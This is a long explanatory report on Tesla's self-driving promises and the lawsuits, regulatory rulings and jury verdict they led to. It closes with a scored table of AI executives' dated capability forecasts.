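In July 2022 testimony for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, then Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made the film. Claims Journal (2023) reported from the transcript that Tesla had staged it to show abilities the system did not have, such as stopping at a red light and pulling away on green. The car followed a route that Tesla had mapped in advance, and drivers had to take over during test runs. One test car hit a fence while trying to park itself.

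Elluswamy said the film was meant "to portray what was possible to build into the system", not what customers could buy in 2016, according to Xural's *Tesla’s 2016 video promoting self-driving technology was staged, company’s engineer testifies*. Carmakers often show prototypes for the same reason. But Musk's tweet was in the present tense, and it misled people about what the car could do.

The film is weaker evidence about his forecasts, because an executive who has watched a car finish a difficult route, even after several failures, may sincerely think two more years will be enough. Andrej Karpathy made much the same mistake after his perfect ride in a Google car.

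### The case that Musk meant it

Musk has admitted that his forecasts were wrong. On the July 2023 results call he described himself as "the boy who cried FSD", but then predicted success by the end of that year. He was also too optimistic about factories, new models and solar roofs, where everyone could see within months that he was late. That looks more like a habit than a scheme to sell self-driving. In May 2019 he bought $25 million of Tesla shares at the price other investors were paying, but this is weak evidence that he believed his dates, because it added only about 0.3 per cent to a stake worth some $8 billion.

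CleanTechnica's *Honest Thinking* argues that Musk believed his dates, though its writer, who bought a Model 3 in 2019, has lost faith in them. The writer thinks Musk underestimated the problem and trusted his team's method too much. The writer also recalls Musk saying that Tesla could have gamed its promised coast-to-coast drive in 2018. A company that only wanted to impress investors might well have done that. But Tesla had already done something similar for its 2016 film.

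The remark about "extrapolating" is better evidence because it came from colleagues who did not endorse his forecast. They might have been protecting their boss, but it is easy to make the mistake of extrapolating from early progress in self-driving.

Musk's record alone cannot show whether he was sincere. Every year from 2019 to 2023, he predicted some form of success by the end of the year. If he had been 90 per cent sure each time and good at judging his chances, and the five outcomes were independent, the probability of missing all five would be 1 in 100,000. The outcomes were not independent, since one misjudgement about how hard driving is could make all five predictions wrong. Even so, the record makes it very likely that he either felt less sure than he sounded or was bad at judging his chances.

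Most likely, Musk thought his dates were achievable and exaggerated how certain they were, while some of his engineers and lawyers expected less. The dates would have misled anyone who used them to plan a purchase, whether Musk was lying or had estimated badly. In a fraud case, though, that difference is decisive.

### What investors have to prove

Investors who sue over a company's statements must show, among other things, that a statement was false or misleading when the company made it and that it caused their losses. Forecasts have several legal protections.

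The first covers **puffery**, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. For example, a court can't check a chief executive's claim that the company's software is "mind-blowing."

The second protects opinions. *Omnicare* (2015) involved a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes and had said it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue in three situations. Suppose an executive says, "I think our cars will drive themselves by December, because the new computer passed its tests."

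- The opinion is false if she privately expects it to take five years.
- It contains a false fact if the computer failed its tests.
- It may mislead by omission if she hides something that undercuts its basis, for example that nobody has tested the software on city streets.

The third is the **safe harbour** for forward-looking statements, which Congress created in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. It protects a company's plans and predictions if the company attached meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if investors cannot show that the speaker actually knew the prediction was false. Either is enough, so a company that gave good enough warnings may be protected whatever its executives believed.

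Investors must also establish **scienter**, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness so extreme that it amounts to nearly the same thing. Under the 1995 law, they have to set out specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The judge lets the case continue only if that inference is at least as convincing as any innocent explanation.

Investors usually have to do all this without the company's internal documents, because the same law generally blocks them from demanding emails and test results until the judge has ruled that the complaint is good enough. They have to rely on press reports, former employees and public records to describe what an executive knew, which is why the DMV notes were so useful to Tesla's shareholders.

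### An earlier case over the Model 3

Tesla had already won a similar case about factory output. In 2017 it said it would be able to build 5,000 Model 3s a week by the end of the year. That rate equals about 260,000 a year. Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of A Putative Securities Class Action* notes that Tesla was then a niche carmaker producing 76,000 a year. Tesla reached 5,000 in a week about six months late.

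According to Proskauer, the investors in *Wochos v. Tesla* alleged that two employees had told Musk the deadline was impossible. They also alleged that workers were building the few finished cars by hand because the automated line was late. Yet Tesla had described production as "on track". The investors argued that this was a claim about the factory's current state, so the safe harbour should not cover it.

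On 26 January 2021 the Ninth Circuit appeals court sided with Tesla. It held that a statement that a company is on track to reach a goal is part of the forecast. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) explains that the employees' doubts about the goal did not prove scienter either, because the investors had not shown that Musk shared them. This makes it difficult to win with evidence like Moore's remarks to the DMV, since an executive who is told that a deadline is impossible, but disagrees, can announce it without committing fraud.

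### How the self-driving case failed

Shareholders filed *Lamontagne v. Tesla* in February 2023 on behalf of people who had bought Tesla stock in the previous four years. The period began on 19 February 2019, when Musk said drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel by the end of 2020. Two pension funds from Oakland County, Michigan, led the case.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the investors' lawsuit on 30 September 2024. She found that most of the statements were forward-looking and protected by the safe harbour, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk and Tesla made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024). *Tesla Defeats Investor Lawsuit Over Musk's Autopilot Marketing* (Graf, 2024) reported that she gave the investors a month to improve their complaint. She entered a final judgment for Tesla that November,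 and the investors appealed.

On 2 December 2025, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025). Their decision covers three groups of statements. On safety, the judges understood Musk to mean that a driver using Tesla's system was safer than a driver without it, not that the car was safer alone. On capability, they noted that he had called the software "capable of zero intervention drives" but had also said he still had to intervene. Both remarks are consistent with a car that sometimes finishes a trip without help.

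The third group contained eight statements about timing. At least four were clearly opinions, so *Omnicare* applied, and the investors had not shown that Musk disbelieved them. The judges found that the investors had not adequately alleged that the others were false. They then considered whether all the evidence together suggested fraud.

| The investors' evidence | The judges' answer |
|---|---|
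| Tesla told the DMV that its software was Level 2 | Tesla was discussing one feature, and it never said Musk's date was impossible |
| Musk said he was deeply involved in the engineering | The investors did not identify anything he learned that contradicted his statements |
| Former employees described problems with the software | Their accounts were vague, or left Musk's knowledge to guesswork |
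| Musk sold a large part of his available shares | He sold after bad news had come out, and he needed cash to buy Twitter |

Tesla's warnings also counted against the investors. The company had repeatedly told them that development might take longer than planned because the technology was highly complex and constantly evolving. The judges thought that a company trying to deceive investors about its schedule would be less likely to warn them it might slip. That is reasonable for one forecast, but Tesla could attach the same warning every year, and investors could not tell from it whether the chance of a delay was 10 per cent or 90.

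The judges were rather generous to Tesla in how they read the DMV evidence. They were right that a letter from late 2020 cannot show that a statement from 2019 was false. They also stressed that Tesla had been "equivocal" about reaching full autonomy by the end of the year. But in January 2021, after the DMV had received both letters, Musk publicly said he was "highly confident" that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. The gap between his confidence and his staff's is the best evidence the investors had, and the judges did not discuss it directly in their decision.

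Musk received about $39.4 billion from the share sales, including a profit of nearly $34 billion, according to Stempel. At the appeal hearing, the investors argued that he "clearly needed to boost Tesla's share price to buy Twitter", in the words of Law360's *Lamontagne v. Tesla, Inc. et al*. The judges took the Twitter purchase as an innocent reason for selling. Both accounts could be true, since someone who has to sell shares also benefits from a high price. But nearly every chief executive gains from a high share price, so if a financial motive were enough to show fraud, almost any missed forecast could lead to a trial.

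The same three judges refused the investors' request to reconsider, Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported in January. The case formally closed on 29 December 2025, according to Tesla's *Commitments and Contingencies*.

### The court did not endorse the forecasts

Tesla won because the complaint was inadequate. No judge or jury heard Musk explain his dates under oath, compared them with Tesla's test results or decided whether they were reasonable. A forecast can be careless, far too confident and wrong by six years without meeting the legal definition of fraud.

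The safe harbour is not available to some companies that have recently broken anti-fraud rules. The appeals judges did not decide whether Tesla's 2018 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, disqualified it. They also did not decide whether Musk's statements had caused the investors' losses. They left both questions open because they had already found that the investors had not adequately alleged falsity or scienter.

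That second question could have been difficult for the shareholders. The DMV notes became public on 7 May 2021, and Tesla's shares rose 1.3 per cent that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021). If the market had believed Musk's date, the price should have fallen on news that his own engineer didn't believe it. Investors may already have been discounting the date.

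### The robotaxi suit in Texas

In a newer case, shareholders sued Tesla, Musk and other executives on 4 August 2025 over the Austin taxi service, accusing them of hiding the risk that the cars were dangerous. Insurance Journal (2025) describes robotaxis speeding, braking suddenly, driving over a curb and dropping passengers in the middle of multilane roads. The suit covers people who bought shares between April 2023 and the day the service opened, 22 June 2025.

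BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla, Elon Musk sued by shareholders over Robotaxi claims* (2025) reports that the statements the suit challenges include Musk's April remark that Tesla was "laser-focused" on bringing robotaxis to Austin in June. That remark is a weak basis for a claim about timing, because the service did open in June and a court might call "laser-focused" puffery. The allegation that Tesla concealed safety problems is more promising, because it concerns what the cars could do at the time, which Tesla was in a position to know.

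The losses may be hard to prove. Tesla's shares rose 8.2 per cent on the first day of trading after the launch. Insurance Journal reports that they then fell 6.1 per cent over two trading days, which erased about $68 billion of market value. That still left them between 1 and 2 per cent above their price before the launch.

On 20 April 2026, Tesla asked the Texas court to dismiss the case, which it listed among its open lawsuits in its next quarterly report (Tesla, 2026). Tesla argues that it has already defeated "nearly identical allegations" in California, according to *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (Ruscoe, 2026). The Texas judge does not have to follow the California result, because Texas is in a different federal circuit and the Ninth Circuit decided the California case in a memorandum that sets no precedent.

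General Motors investors also lost in court after accusing the company of exaggerating how advanced and safe Cruise's cars were. In February 2026 a federal court in Michigan dismissed the last of their claims against the company and its officers, according to *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), an announcement by Paul, Weiss, the company's own lawyers.

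### The risk of being sincerely wrong

Musk can lose a fraud case when his statements aren't distant forecasts. Twitter's shareholders won a verdict against him over statements that cast doubt on his agreement to buy the company. In July 2026 the judge reduced the verdict but refused him a new trial, according to Law360's *Musk Loses New Trial Bid In Twitter Investor Fraud Suit*. Musk had direct knowledge of that agreement because he was a party to it, whereas nobody could know in 2019 exactly when a Tesla would drive itself.

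Executives who forecast a new technology therefore have an incentive to give early dates. An early date can attract customers, staff and investors straight away, while the law does not reward a cautious forecaster for being accurate. If the early date proves wrong, investors can seldom recover their losses unless they can show that the executive knew it was unrealistic.

The rules can even favour an executive who avoids finding out how likely a date is. Suppose one chief executive asks her engineers for written odds, learns that they see a 20 per cent chance of success this year, and announces "this year" anyway. Another announces the same date without asking. The written estimate would give investors strong evidence against the first. The second still faces some risk, because courts can treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, but investors would have much less to put in their complaint.

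Congress accepted this because companies had complained before 1995 that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast failed and the stock price fell, which gave them a reason to publish no forecasts. A rule that punished every bad estimate would discourage honest, useful projections. Damages would also come largely from the company, so current shareholders would be paying former ones.

Car buyers and regulators do not always have to prove what Musk believed, because an advertisement can break consumer-protection law by misleading people even if the seller was sincere. California won a finding against Tesla on that basis. Private claims still face other obstacles. Claims Journal reported that an appeals court threw out the order that had let Full Self-Driving buyers in California sue Tesla as a class.

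## How did regulators and juries respond to the marketing?

California's DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers and issues permits for self-driving cars, found in December 2025 that Tesla had misled buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Federal safety regulators, European officials and a Florida jury also looked mainly at what Tesla's cars could do at the time. None of them penalised the company for missing a date.

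### The California case

California's DMV began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading ‘Autopilot’ marketing*. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" and to a sentence on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla had used much the same sentence since 2016, but the case covered advertisements from May 2021 onwards. The DMV argued that the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published those words, and still could not.

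Juliet Cox, an administrative law judge, heard the case from 21 to 25 July 2025. Such judges hear disputes between state agencies and the businesses they license. On 20 November she proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California, which the agency could accept or change. She found that Tesla's naming "follows a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", Electrek reported.

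California is Tesla's biggest US market. Buyers there registered roughly 200,000 new Teslas in 2024, or about 16,000 every 30 days. A one-month ban would probably have delayed many of those purchases rather than prevented them.

On 16 December the DMV adopted Cox's findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla time to avoid the sales suspension. According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could comply either by no longer calling its driver-assistance software Autopilot or by confirming that its cars worked without a human actively monitoring them, which would have made the advertising true.

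Tesla gave up the Autopilot name in January 2026, when it stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February the DMV announced that Tesla had complied and would keep its licences. The DMV announced no fine and no refunds for buyers. The case took more than four years from the start of the investigation, whereas the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after a crash.

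Tesla stopped offering Full Self-Driving as a one-time purchase on the day of the DMV's deadline, which leads Electrek to suspect that the company reorganised its whole driver-assistance business around the order. The timing is suggestive, but Tesla had another reason to prefer subscriptions, because Musk's pay award includes a target for them.

### Conflicting accounts of the case

Reports of the case disagree on three points.

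Sources give different dates for the California DMV's accusations against Tesla. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), from the DMV itself, gives November 2023, while Insurance Journal gives 2022. Newspapers covered the accusations in August 2022, so 2022 is right for the start of the case. The 2023 date probably refers to an amended version.

The DMV announced that Tesla had 60 days to comply, until 14 February 2026. Condon (2026) gives 90 days in *California regulators decide not to suspend Tesla sales in the state*, and Insurance Journal reported that the DMV had put the sales suspension on hold for 90 days. Both figures can be right if Tesla had to act within 60 days and the suspension could not begin until a month later. The DMV declared Tesla compliant on day 63.

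The finding covered both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Both terms appear in the December announcement and in the opening summary of California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). A later passage in the 2026 announcement mentions only Autopilot, which makes the finding look narrower than it was. The order required Tesla to change only the Autopilot name because the company had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" during the case.

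### Tesla's defence

Tesla's lawyer told the hearing that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that cars with either system need supervision and are not autonomous. This argument has some merit, because Tesla's manuals tell drivers to pay attention and the cars warn drivers who don't, so an owner would soon learn that the software needs watching. But customers choose the package by its name and description, often before driving the car.

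Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the Autopilot name since 2014 and the Full Self-Driving name since 2016. The DMV was slow to act, but its silence did not amount to approval. After the decision, Tesla said that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem. The DMV's case was about whether the advertisements were misleading, so it did not depend on complaints.

On 13 February 2026, four days before the DMV confirmed its compliance, Tesla sued to overturn the ruling. It argued that the agency had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. Tesla wants to use both names again, ArcaMax reported. It may also want to remove a finding that customers could cite in their own lawsuits, even though an appeals court has since thrown out the classes in the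 Californian buyers' case.

### Federal recalls and investigations

NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, deals with unsafe vehicles, not advertising. When it or a carmaker finds a safety defect, the carmaker has to recall the cars and fix them for free. Tesla usually fixes them by sending new software over the internet, so owners may not have to take a recalled car in for service.

| Recall | Cars | Problem |
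|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | About 54,000 | Full Self-Driving could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour |
| February 2023 | About 363,000 | Full Self-Driving could break speed limits and traffic laws at junctions |
| December 2023 | About 2 million | Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive |

The last recall followed an investigation that began after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It also warned that the name might lead drivers to trust the system too much. It then began investigating whether Tesla's fix had worked, because some cars had crashed after receiving it.

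NHTSA came closest to regulating Tesla's marketing in May 2024, when it emailed the company about its social media posts. Tesla had been sharing stories of customers who relied on Full Self-Driving, including one whose car took him to hospital during a heart attack. NHTSA thought such posts encouraged people to treat the car as a chauffeur, and asked Tesla to revisit its public messages. The email was only a request, and it concerned what the existing software could do.

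Since then the agency has focused on how the software drives. In October 2025 it opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and entering the wrong lane. Those reports included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Its separate investigation of how the software performs in glare and fog could also lead to a recall.

NHTSA is reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, a much earlier stage than the Claims Journal headline *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) might suggest. Anyone can petition the agency to investigate a possible defect. NHTSA received this petition, which links to three videos, on 23 September 2026. On 9 October it opened a review to decide whether to grant the petition, according to its *ODI Resume* (2026). The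 review covers an estimated 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs and lists no crashes or injuries.

If the allegation is true, the fault is more serious than it would be in a customer's car, because most of these robotaxis have nobody on board who is responsible for slowing down. *美国监管评估特斯拉新指控* (凤凰AI研究院, 2026) notes that Waymo had a similar problem and recalled its vehicles because they had failed to slow or stop in time for school buses. NHTSA is also examining the technical data Tesla used to certify that the Cybercab meets federal standards.

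### The Justice Department and the SEC

In the autumn of 2024, the Justice Department and the SEC were both investigating whether Tesla had made misleading claims about Autopilot, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Clears Hurdle in Suit Over Self-Driving Tech*. In principle, the Justice Department could bring criminal fraud charges over such claims, and the SEC could sue Tesla for misleading investors.

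Tesla has disclosed little about either inquiry. In a 2023 filing reported by InsideEVs, it acknowledged that the Justice Department had requested documents about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, in some cases by subpoena. By April 2026 its wording was more general, listing the Justice Department and the SEC among several bodies that regularly send it requests, on subjects including self-driving and robotaxis. Tesla added that, to its knowledge, no agency in an ongoing investigation had concluded that "any wrongdoing occurred".

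That statement does not clear Tesla, because investigators rarely tell a company their conclusions before they act. The list also does not show which agency was asking about which subject. But at least five years had passed since Musk predicted robotaxis for 2020, and neither agency had brought a case over his self-driving dates. The SEC had moved much faster over his 2018 tweet about taking Tesla private, suing him within two months. He had claimed that funding for the deal was already "secured", which investigators could check against past events.

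### Rules on names

A California law passed in 2022 and in force since January 2023 bars carmakers and dealers from naming or describing a partly automated feature in a way that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself.

In July 2020 a Munich court ruled for a group that polices unfair competition and barred Tesla from using phrases such as "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving" in German advertisements. Tesla had also promised on its website that automatic driving in towns would arrive by the end of the year. Few courts have considered an advertisement with a deadline in it, but this one was mainly concerned that Tesla gave the impression its cars could already drive themselves, and legally do so in Germany.

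Tesla kept the name Full Self-Driving in Europe until it needed regulators there to approve the software. Late on 8 October 2026, it changed "FSD (Supervised)" to "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, according to *Tesla nennt FSD in Europa jetzt „Assisted Driving“* (Schock, 2026). Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, had called the old name misleading. The regulators' reason was that drivers must supervise constantly and remain fully responsible, according to *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (The News International, 2026).

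Tesla dropped "Self-Driving" from the software's name in Europe to help win approval, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). The software apparently stayed the same, and in the United States it is still called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). European officials had more influence over the name than California did because Tesla needed their consent to sell the feature widely. In California, Tesla had been selling the package for years before the DMV acted.

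In China, Tesla dropped the name "FSD" in March 2025 and renamed the software "Intelligent Assisted Driving". The following month, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, the industry ministry responded by telling carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving" when advertising driver assistance. The restrictions applied to the whole industry. Much of the problem involved companies other than Tesla, as Chinese carmakers had been competing over similar names.

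### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour, past a stop sign and a flashing red light, and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

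Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, and the case reached a jury in Miami in July 2025. Tesla blamed McGee, who had looked away from the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. It argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. In 2023, juries in two California cases had accepted that Autopilot was not to blame for the crashes.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the marketing evidence in the judge's pre-trial opinion included Musk's prediction that soon "having a human intervene will decrease safety". It also included Tesla's staged 2016 film, which opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". At trial, McGee admitted that he had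 trusted the technology too much.

The jury had to decide whether Tesla had designed Autopilot badly or failed to warn drivers properly, and whether its conduct deserved punishment. It did not have to decide whether any particular statement by Musk was false, because Judge Beth Bloom had dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial. The jury heard Musk's forecasts as evidence of what a driver might have believed about the car he already had.

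On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million. According to the law firm WSHB, this was the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

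It is impossible to tell whether the jury punished Tesla for the marketing, for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, or for both. Tesla evidently thought the marketing had mattered. When it asked the court to throw out the verdict, it argued that the plaintiffs should not have been allowed to use Musk's past statements about autonomy (Hawkins, *Tesla asks court to toss wrongful death verdict*).

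Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed the following month to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury had put most of the blame on the driver. A coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that the verdict would require carmakers to install safety features that were not standard in the industry.

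The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). The effect of the limit depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. Three times Tesla's $43 million share is about $128 million, which would cut the total Tesla owes to roughly $170 million. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, so the existing punitive award would already be within the limit.

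Electrek opposes the limit because it sees punitive damages as the way to make a company pay for overselling its technology. But even the full $243 million is small for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The trial may hurt Tesla more by showing lawyers for other injured people how to use Musk's statements.

### New names and more dates

| Where | What Tesla changed | When |
|---|---|---|
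| United States | Added "(Supervised)" to Full Self-Driving | 2024 |
| China | Adopted "Intelligent Assisted Driving" | March 2025 |
| United States and Canada | Stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product | January 2026 |
| Europe | Adopted "Tesla Assisted Driving" | October 2026 |

These changes make the product easier to understand. The name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" shows buyers that a person has to watch the road, which the name used in 2016 did not. The recall of 2 million cars also added warnings for drivers who stop paying attention. Tesla now tells shareholders in a footnote that its supervised software does not make a car autonomous.

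Musk and Tesla kept making forecasts throughout. In January 2026, while Tesla still had weeks left to satisfy the DMV, Musk predicted that fully autonomous cars would operate in a quarter to half of the United States by the end of the year. The DMV's order did not prohibit this forecast. Lambert reported that on 21 October, thirteen days after the name change in Europe, Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' cars for 2027.

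A regulator can compare a product's name with what the car can do now and order the company to change the name. But it cannot check a forecast for next year until the year is over, and by then customers have paid and the company has usually given a new date. Musk also gave most of his dates in interviews and on investor calls, which rules for car advertisements may not cover. Tesla therefore had to describe its current software more accurately, but it could keep selling that software to people who expected it to do much more soon.

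## How have AI companies' own dated forecasts turned out?

Leaders of AI companies have also given dates, and enough of those dates have passed to check them directly. Their programming forecasts have run months late. Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any person failed once and is about to fail again. In mathematics, the people who were wrong were mostly outsiders, who expected the big results a decade or more later than they came.

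### Eleven forecasts

The table separates what AI can do (capability), how much people use it (adoption) and what that does to work (economic effect).

| About | Made | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | April 2024 | Elon Musk, xAI: AI "smarter than any one human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Capability | January 2025 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind: "close to solving" a famous open problem in mathematics | July 2026 | Missed by two months: OpenAI solved it in September |
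| Capability | March 2025 | Anthropic: "powerful AI" that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields | Early 2027 | Still running |
| Capability | June 2025 | Musk: AI "smarter than any human at anything" | End of 2026 | Still running, and very unlikely |
| Capability | October 2025 | OpenAI: an intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Capability | November 2025 | OpenAI: AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Met, and far exceeded |
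| Adoption | January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Partly met |
| Adoption | March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic: AI writes "90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Missed: about half at Anthropic |
| Adoption | March 2025 | Amodei: AI may write "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Missed: about 80 per cent at Anthropic in mid-2026 |
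| Adoption | 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg, Meta: AI writes most of the code for Meta's AI work | Late 2026 | Probably met |
| Economic effect | February 2026 | Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft: AI automates most white-collar tasks | August 2027 | Still running |

Eight of the eleven forecasts have a result. Three were met, one was partly met and four were missed. The eleven are well-known forecasts, not a random sample. *2025 in AI predictions* scored a wider collection and found that most predictions about 2025 overestimated AI. Its author, Taylor, also warned of a selection effect, since people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI.

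### Smarter than any human

Musk runs the AI company xAI as well as Tesla. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025, Fortune (2024) reported. He gave no test for this. Taylor judged the forecast mostly false but hard to score, because AI is so much better at some things than others. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Yet that October people still found AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, too unreliable to use, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

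In June 2025 Musk gave a definition, "smarter than any human at anything", and said this would come that year or "next year for sure". At Davos in January 2026 he said it might come by the end of the year and "no later than next year", according to NDTV (2026). In seven months, his deadline had moved from 2026 to 2027. AI can now prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but Musk's definition also includes practical work such as running a café. Wiblin described experiments in which AI managers handled the staff, suppliers and paperwork of a real café and shop, and concluded in July that AI was still pretty bad at this kind of messy work.

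Anthropic's forecast is easier to check because it lists requirements. Powerful AI must match Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, use every interface that a person doing digital work uses, reason by itself for hours, days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. AI has come closest to Nobel-level work in mathematics and programming. Reaching that level in most disciplines is much harder, and Anthropic has only a few months left to do it.

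Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, did better with a narrower forecast. He predicted in 2025 that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. METR, a research group, measures this by how long a human professional would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. By July 2026 the best models often finished tasks that would take a professional 12 to 24 hours. Whether the forecast came true depends on the reliability required, because at 80 per cent success the best result METR had published by early May was just over three hours. Suleyman's prediction that AI would act over "infinitely long time horizons" by the end of 2026 is not close to coming true on either measure.

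### Who writes the code?

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Journalists sometimes dropped the "may", as in a photo caption in Fore (2025), *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*.

The forecast is most accurate if it covers only Anthropic, but even then Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated in October 2025, a month after the deadline, that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic's staff merged into shared code. A few teams had reached 90 per cent. Counting every script that someone ran once and threw away would bring the company's total closer to 90, but people don't usually measure a programmer's output that way. The forecast was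 further off for the industry as a whole. Microsoft put its own share at roughly 30 per cent in mid-2025, according to *Dario Amodei Predicted AI Would Write All Code in 12 Months*, though that figure predates the deadline.

Amodei did not concede that his prediction had been wrong. That autumn he told an interviewer that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research pointed out that he had an incentive to imply both that his forecast was right and that AI was progressing quickly.

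In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, Fortune (2026) reported. But around the middle of the year Anthropic's own figure was 80 per cent, according to Wiblin. Unless the two figures measure different things, Cherny exaggerated, and the 90 per cent forecast was at least nine months late. The 80 per cent figure is also the reason to think Zuckerberg was right about Meta, because he forecast only that AI would write "most" of the code, and he allowed 12 to 18 months.

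The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up the work. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much. Amodei has since made a more ambitious forecast, saying at Davos in January 2026 that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. That period ends in January 2027.

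### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI was on course for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal. It defined an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

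OpenAI reported that by mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by its human researchers. The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. But humans intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

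OpenAI's claim is reasonable, since a human intern also needs direction. But it is generous to OpenAI, which set and defined the goal, measured the result itself, and used an AI system to judge whether the agents had completed their tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had reached the goal "according to its own metrics".

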